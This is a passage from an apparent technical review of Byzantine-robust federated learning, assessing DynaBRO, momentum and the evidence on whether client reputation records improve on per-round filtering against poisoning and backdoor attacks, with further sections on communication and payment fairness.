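Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, examined what lies between a fixed set of attackers and one that changes constantly. Their method, DynaBRO, replaces long memory with extra computation. Averaging over many examples within a single round reduces noise just as momentum does, but doing this directly would take about $T$ gradients per client in every one of $T$ rounds. DynaBRO uses a cheaper procedure:

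1. The server tosses a coin until it lands heads, and calls the number of tosses $J$.
2. Each client computes up to $2^J$ gradients for the current model and averages them in batches of 1, $2^{J-1}$ and $2^J$.
3. The server applies a robust rule to each batch size separately, giving $g^0$, $g^{J-1}$ and $g^J$.
4. It updates the model with $g^0 + 2^J(g^J - g^{J-1})$. If $J$ is too large, or the last two results differ suspiciously, it uses $g^0$ alone.

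Large batches are rare but are weighted heavily when they occur. With 10,000 rounds, and ignoring the check for suspicious differences, the expected result is the same as if each client computed 8,192 gradients in every round, though each computes only about 20 per round on average.

DynaBRO uses nothing from earlier rounds, so changing attackers between rounds does not affect it. Changes matter only if they happen during a round, while clients are still computing their gradients. Dorfman and colleagues proved that the method learns almost as fast as with a fixed set of attackers if such changes affect no more than about $\sqrt{T}$ of the $T$ rounds, or roughly 100 out of 10,000. Beyond that, the error grows in proportion to the number of affected rounds. The proof assumes that clients have the same kind of data, that the noise in honest clients' gradients never exceeds a known limit, and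 that attackers are always a minority.

Worker momentum can fail if the set of malicious clients changes only about $\sqrt{T}$ times in $T$ rounds. A client that recovers from an attack keeps the bad gradients in its momentum average, so an attacker that moves from client to client can contaminate many averages at once. Dorfman and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 17 clients, eight of them malicious, and chose a new set of attackers at regular intervals. Momentum with $\beta = 0.99$ failed when the set changed every 100 rounds, while $\beta = 0.9$ still worked well when it changed every 20. DynaBRO, without its check for suspicious differences, was stable throughout. On CIFAR-10, momentum with $\beta = 0.9$ did slightly better than DynaBRO when few clients were malicious at any one time, and much worse when many were.

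Reputation scores face the same constraint, because verdicts from before a client changes no longer describe its behavior. If the set of attackers changes every 100 rounds, the server can collect the five verdicts it needs with the 97% filter in time, but not the 200 it needs with the 30% filter. By the time the server has enough evidence against a hijacked client, the owner may have repaired it, and the server would be excluding an honest client.

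## What experiments show reputation adds to per-round filtering

The calculations in the previous section predict that a reputation record adds little to a filter that already catches most attacks, but could add more to a weak filter after many rounds. Researchers can test this by running the same filter with and without the record. Few have done so, and most of those who did found small gains.

### What a fair test needs

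A fair test changes nothing but the memory. It should also include the cases that are hardest for a reputation system:

- attackers who know how the server computes scores and try to keep theirs high;
- clients who miss rounds or rejoin under a new name;
- honest clients with rare data, with a separate count of how often the server rejects or excludes them.

*Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* isolates the effect of memory across rounds well. It compares one version that weights clients by their usefulness in the current round with another that uses a trust score carried over from earlier rounds. For each random seed, all versions use the same data split, attackers and participation schedule. Trust does not affect which clients take part, because otherwise the versions would learn from different clients' data. The study assumes verified identities and does not test backdoors, so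 it covers only part of the list.

A reputation record needs repeated observations of each client, so missed rounds matter. *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (2026) proves that detectors that test each client's own history are likely to fail when clients take part only occasionally. If each client has a 10% chance of joining each round and the server needs five observations within 20 rounds, only about 4% of clients will supply enough.

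The two versions should also reject honest updates equally often. A server that excludes clients because of their record rejects more updates than its filter would alone, so it will usually stop more attackers too. A stricter filter that ignores past rounds might stop just as many.

Finally, the test needs many repetitions. Tusar and Sazid ran every configuration with six random seeds. In a pilot with three seeds, one of their methods had shown a large and statistically significant advantage, but the advantage disappeared when they added three more seeds.

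### Why most comparisons do not isolate memory

Most papers compare a complete reputation system with somebody else's filter, so they change the filter and add memory at the same time. *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, for example, reports 67.3% accuracy under the ALIE attack, compared with 58.4% for Krum, and attributes the gain to its system's long-term memory. But the system also tests updates on a public benchmark, which Krum does not use, and Krum keeps only one update per round. In experiments by Abed and colleagues on unevenly distributed medical images, Krum reached 45.5% accuracy without any attack, while plain averaging reached 77.6%. A system can therefore beat Krum by a wide margin just by keeping more updates.

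Younesi and colleagues also compare their system mainly with different filters, as do Parsa and colleagues. The tests of AFA did not isolate the effect of memory either. Chu and colleagues compared their system with residual-based weighting, but the two differ in more than memory.

Changing the filter can matter more than adding memory. In one of Tusar and Sazid's tests, replacing FLTrust with their own filter, without memory, lowered the average attack success rate from 58% to 40%. In another test, adding memory to that filter lowered the average rate by ten points.

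### R2CFL with and without reputation

Bouchiha and Blanc's experiments on their system, R2CFL, come close to a fair test of what reputation adds. Its underlying filter is nearest-neighbour mixing. The server replaces each update with an average of that update and the ones most similar to it, then applies Multi-Krum to the results. The full version gives clients with higher reputations more weight in these averages.

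Suppose a server averages updates from one malicious client with a reputation score of 0.08 and five honest clients with scores of 0.8. If the server assigns half of the total weight by reputation, the malicious update makes up 9% of the average, compared with 17% without reputation.

Bouchiha and Blanc tested both versions with 20 clients, six of them malicious, on FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs. They used three attacks. Neurotoxin plants a backdoor in parameters that matter little to the main task, A3FL plants one with an optimised trigger, and OMP lowers accuracy with updates designed to escape detection. The backdoor attackers were active only in rounds 60 to 80, while OMP ran throughout. The table shows the results on uneven data as percentages.

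| Dataset and attack | True positives, no reputation | True positives, reputation | False positives, no reputation | False positives, reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, Neurotoxin | 96.3 | 96.8 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| FashionMNIST, A3FL | 96.0 | 96.2 | 25.6 | 25.5 |
| FashionMNIST, OMP | 99.3 | 99.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| GTSRB, Neurotoxin | 96.0 | 96.0 | 23.5 | 22.9 |
| GTSRB, A3FL | 95.2 | 96.0 | 23.6 | 22.9 |
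| GTSRB, OMP | 99.2 | 99.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, Neurotoxin | 98.7 | 99.0 | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| CIFAR-10, A3FL | 98.4 | 98.4 | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| CIFAR-10, OMP | 99.7 | 99.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Results on evenly distributed data were just as close. Across all 18 settings, the true positive rates never differed by more than 0.8 percentage points, which is one of the 126 malicious updates that six attackers send over 21 active rounds. The largest difference in false positive rates was 2.1 points, on evenly distributed CIFAR-10 data, where the rate was lower with reputation.

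The false positive rates of about 25% are a poor measure of either version, because they depend mostly on how many updates the filter has to reject. The FashionMNIST figures are consistent with six rejections per round, or 600 in 100 rounds, although the stated settings imply seven per round. About 122 of the 600 rejected updates are malicious. The other 478 are among the 1,874 honest updates, which gives a false positive rate of 25.5%. Most of these false positives occur in the 79 rounds without an attack, when the filter has only honest updates to reject.

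Reputation still made little difference when detection became harder and the filter left more room for improvement. As Bouchiha and Blanc increased the number of clients from 20 to 100, the true positive rate fell from 97% to 85% without reputation and from 96% to 86% with it. They conclude that reputation closely follows the underlying filter and neither improves nor worsens its error rates.

### Delayed attacks and other claims for R2CFL

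Bouchiha and Blanc claim one advantage for reputation. They write that it gave the lowest attack success rate no matter when the attack began, and that its lead grew slightly the later the attack began. Their figures for the A3FL attack on uneven FashionMNIST data do not support this.

| Attack begins | Attack success, no reputation | Attack success, reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | 9.8% | 9.7% |
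| Round 30 | 9.7% | 9.6% |
| Round 60 | 9.6% | 9.6% |

The lead is at most 0.1 percentage points, and it disappears at the longest delay. The rates are also about what a model without a backdoor would produce, because if the test adds the trigger to images from all ten classes, about 10% of them already belong to the attacker's target class. Both versions had stopped the backdoor, so the test cannot show whether memory helps against an attacker who waits.

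In the same test, Multi-Krum without mixing wrongly rejected 7% of honest updates when the attack began immediately, 18% when it began in round 30 and 26% when it began in round 60. Bouchiha and Blanc suggest that attackers who wait have more time to blend in. A simpler explanation that fits the numbers is that Multi-Krum rejects seven updates in every round, and all seven are honest until the attack begins.

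They also credit reputation for R2CFL's advantage over Multi-Krum when the filter keeps only ten of the 20 updates. With three attackers, R2CFL then wrongly rejected 25% of honest updates, compared with 49% for Multi-Krum. They didn't test nearest-neighbour mixing without reputation in this comparison, so the mixing could account for the whole advantage.

R2CFL's memory may also be too short for a good test of reputation. According to the published formulas, the weight on a client's previous score falls as the server relies more on reputation. At the recommended settings, it drops from 0.95 to 0.475 after the warm-up, if the influence of reputation stops growing at that point. The latest two rounds then make up 77% of the score. If the code follows these formulas, the experiments provide little evidence about a record that covers a hundred rounds.

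Relying entirely on reputation in the mixing made detection worse. The true positive rate on traffic signs fell from 96 or 97% to between 91 and 92%. This is probably because a client with a score of 0.08 then contributes only 2% of its own mixed update. The other 98% comes from its neighbours, so the mixed update looks honest and passes the filter. The mixed update is also nearly harmless, which would explain why the attack success rate rose by less than half a percentage point.

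Bouchiha and Blanc also compare how far apart different filters push the scores of honest and malicious clients. These scores do not come from training runs. They simulated verdicts from each filter's measured error rates and computed the scores that would result. The outcome largely restates the error rates, since one formula reproduces every published gap to within 0.03:

$$\text{gap} \approx 0.21 + 0.7 \times (\text{true positive rate} - \text{false positive rate})$$

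The constant 0.21 is the gap between honest and malicious clients' scores that this simulation produces when a filter detects nothing. DeepSight, a filter that groups clients by how their updates change the model's behaviour, rejected nobody, yet honest clients ended with a score of 0.97 and malicious ones with 0.76. The filter's verdicts make up only part of the score. The other part is the graded distance from the other updates, and the simulation evidently gave malicious clients lower marks on it regardless of what the filter detected.

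R2CFL's tests also did not include clients that rejoined or attackers that tried to protect their scores.

### Other tests of memory

Two other studies added memory to a filter and measured the difference. *STAR-FL* (Tabassum and Wu, 2026) tested this against backdoors in image models, and *When to Intervene?* (2026) tested it in models that learn by trial and error. The table compares both with R2CFL and two studies from earlier sections.

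| Study | Filter | Memory | Attack | Effect of adding memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchiha and Blanc | neighbour mixing and Multi-Krum | moving average of evidence from the filter | two backdoors and OMP | true positive rate changes by −0.2 to +0.8 points |
| Tusar and Sazid | similarity to a trusted model | moving average of trust scores | backdoor with a weak trigger | attack success falls from 49% to 39% |
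| Tabassum and Wu, FashionMNIST | clustering of updates | comparison with the client's own past updates | backdoor in every third round | attack success rises from 2.0% to 2.6% |
| Tabassum and Wu, CIFAR-10 | as above | as above | as above | attack success falls from 4.6% to 4.2%, accuracy on the attacked class from 69.2% to 63.8% |
| *When to Intervene?* | direction compared with the median update | accumulated rejections | steering the model towards chosen actions | median damage falls from 90 to 38 points |
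| Nakamura | unusual patterns of parameter changes | sum of all past reports | free-riding | detection improves in 6 of 32 settings and worsens in 24 |

Tusar and Sazid's ten-point gain is too uncertain to rely on. Their six runs varied so much that an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size would require about 100 independent runs of each version, or fewer if the paired runs vary together. Statistically adjusting the current round's scores, without using memory, lowered the average attack success rate slightly further, to 37%.

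Tabassum and Wu's system predicts each client's update from a moving average of its earlier ones and flags clients that deviate from the prediction. This should help against attackers who are active only in every third round. But clustering alone had already reduced the attack success rate to a few per cent. Adding the prediction step raised that rate on FashionMNIST and lowered it on CIFAR-10, by only six and four images respectively out of the 1,000 test images of the attacked class. The loss of more than five points of accuracy on that class is much larger.

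The full system also reverses the update of any parameter on which clients disagree too much. With this step in place, adding the comparison with past updates lowered the attack success rate from 2.8% to 2.3% on FashionMNIST and from 4.6% to 3.2% on CIFAR-10. On FashionMNIST, however, the reversal step alone gave the lowest rate, 1.3%.

*When to Intervene?* offers the best evidence that memory can help. Thirty clients, ten of them malicious, trained a model to land a simulated spacecraft. The attackers interfered only in the roughly 6% of situations where the model was least sure what to do. Damage is the resulting drop in the landing score, where 200 points counts as success. With an existing robust filter, the median damage across three versions of the simulation was 148 points. Checking the direction of each round's updates reduced it to 90, and accumulating evidence from past rejections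 reduced it to 38.

The per-round check rejected only about a third of malicious updates, which left far more room for improvement than in R2CFL. With evidence accumulated across rounds, the server rejected about 98% of malicious updates, but it also rejected 23 to 32% of honest ones. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the gain came from the accumulated evidence and how much from rejecting more updates overall.

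The researchers set their criteria for success in advance, which is rare in this field, and the method did not meet them. Both the median and the worst damage had to stay below 49.7 points, but the worst was 82. The model also had to keep at least 90% of its normal score when there was no attack, but it kept 88.6%.

*Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* reports a much larger benefit. Its full system beat versions without memory and with reputation alone by more than 20 percentage points. Reputation alone failed because attackers did their damage before their scores had fallen. The gain over the version without memory is harder to reconcile with the other studies. A gap that large is plausible only if the filter misses many attacks in a single round but still rejects attackers clearly more often than honest clients.

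### Faster punishment of clients the filter already catches

Remembering past behavior can help the server react faster to an attack without helping it detect the attack sooner. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) tested this outside federated learning, among vehicles that share sensor detections and may invent or hide objects. The screening rule and trust threshold stayed the same, and only the system's access to stored contradictions from earlier messages varied. With that access, the system's trust in an attacker fell faster after screening, but the alarm that triggers the response came no earlier.

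Abed and colleagues measure separately which updates PoCQ rejects and which clients it suspends. On uneven data, PoCQ kept out 93% of updates with added random noise and 91% of updates with reversed signs, but only 0 to 8% of updates from three attacks that imitate honest updates. It suspended eight attackers, almost certainly the four who added noise and the four who reversed signs, whose updates the filter was already rejecting.

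When Abed and colleagues made the random noise weaker, PoCQ rejected at most 13% of the attackers' updates and suspended no attackers. *Enhancing Federated Survival Analysis through Peer-Driven Client Reputation in Healthcare* (2025), a study of patient survival models, similarly found that clients that added a lot of noise lost reputation within the first few rounds, while those that added little took longer to stand out.

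### Less communication and faster training

A reputation system may be useful even if it does not make the model safer. Blocking clients saves communication, as in AFA, and selecting attackers less often means the server has to undo fewer rounds, as in *Fast, Private, and Protected*.

Reputation also seems to help when participants come and go. In a test of *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, 10% of the machines joined or left every minute. More than 89% of rounds succeeded when the system chose participants using a score that included reputation, compared with 64.2% when it chose them at random. But reputation made up only 30% of that score. Hardware, current workload and network delay made up the rest and probably account for much of the difference.

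A system that chooses clients by reputation, such as *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, cannot rely on a privacy benefit of random selection. When a server picks clients at random, outsiders cannot be sure who took part, and this uncertainty strengthens the formal privacy guarantee.

The experiments on training speed do not separate the effect of remembering past rounds from the effect of filtering each round. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* reached 70% accuracy in 84 rounds, compared with 92 for plain averaging. On very uneven data without attackers, it was 4.7 percentage points more accurate. But the server uses a public benchmark to identify useful updates, and it could weight updates by the current round's results without keeping a record. Younesi and colleagues also report faster training, but they compare their system with other methods rather than with a version that keeps no record.

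Parsa and colleagues use learned weights that carry over between rounds, and report higher accuracy than other methods after the same number of exchanges with clients. Each of their training steps takes two exchanges, so to do better, their method has to reach the same accuracy as the others in fewer than half as many steps.

Bouchiha and Blanc's reputation version was also faster, combining the updates of 100 clients in 1.2 seconds, compared with 6.3 seconds for nearest-neighbour mixing without reputation. They attribute the speedup to more efficient code, so it is not a benefit of reputation.

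### Fairer rewards

Payment is a better reason to keep a record, because a single round's verdict is a poor basis for payment. Suppose a filter wrongly rejects a typical honest client's updates 25% of the time, at random. If the client's payment depended on one round, it would have a 25% chance of earning nothing. If payment depended on the share of updates accepted over 100 rounds, the client would usually receive between 67% and 83% of the full amount. An attacker whose updates the filter rejects 96% of the time would receive about 4%. The server can use this record for payments without letting it affect the model.

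If an honest hospital with rare cases had 60% of its updates fail, it would receive only about 40% of the full payment, however long the project ran.

A client's score also depends on the project's filter. In Bouchiha and Blanc's simulation on FashionMNIST, honest clients ended with an average score of 0.82 under R2CFL but about 0.65 under SSMTD, a trust-based method that rejects nearly half of honest updates. A project that paid clients in proportion to their scores would therefore pay about a fifth less for the same honest work under SSMTD. Projects also cannot directly compare their own scores with those from another project unless both use similar filters.
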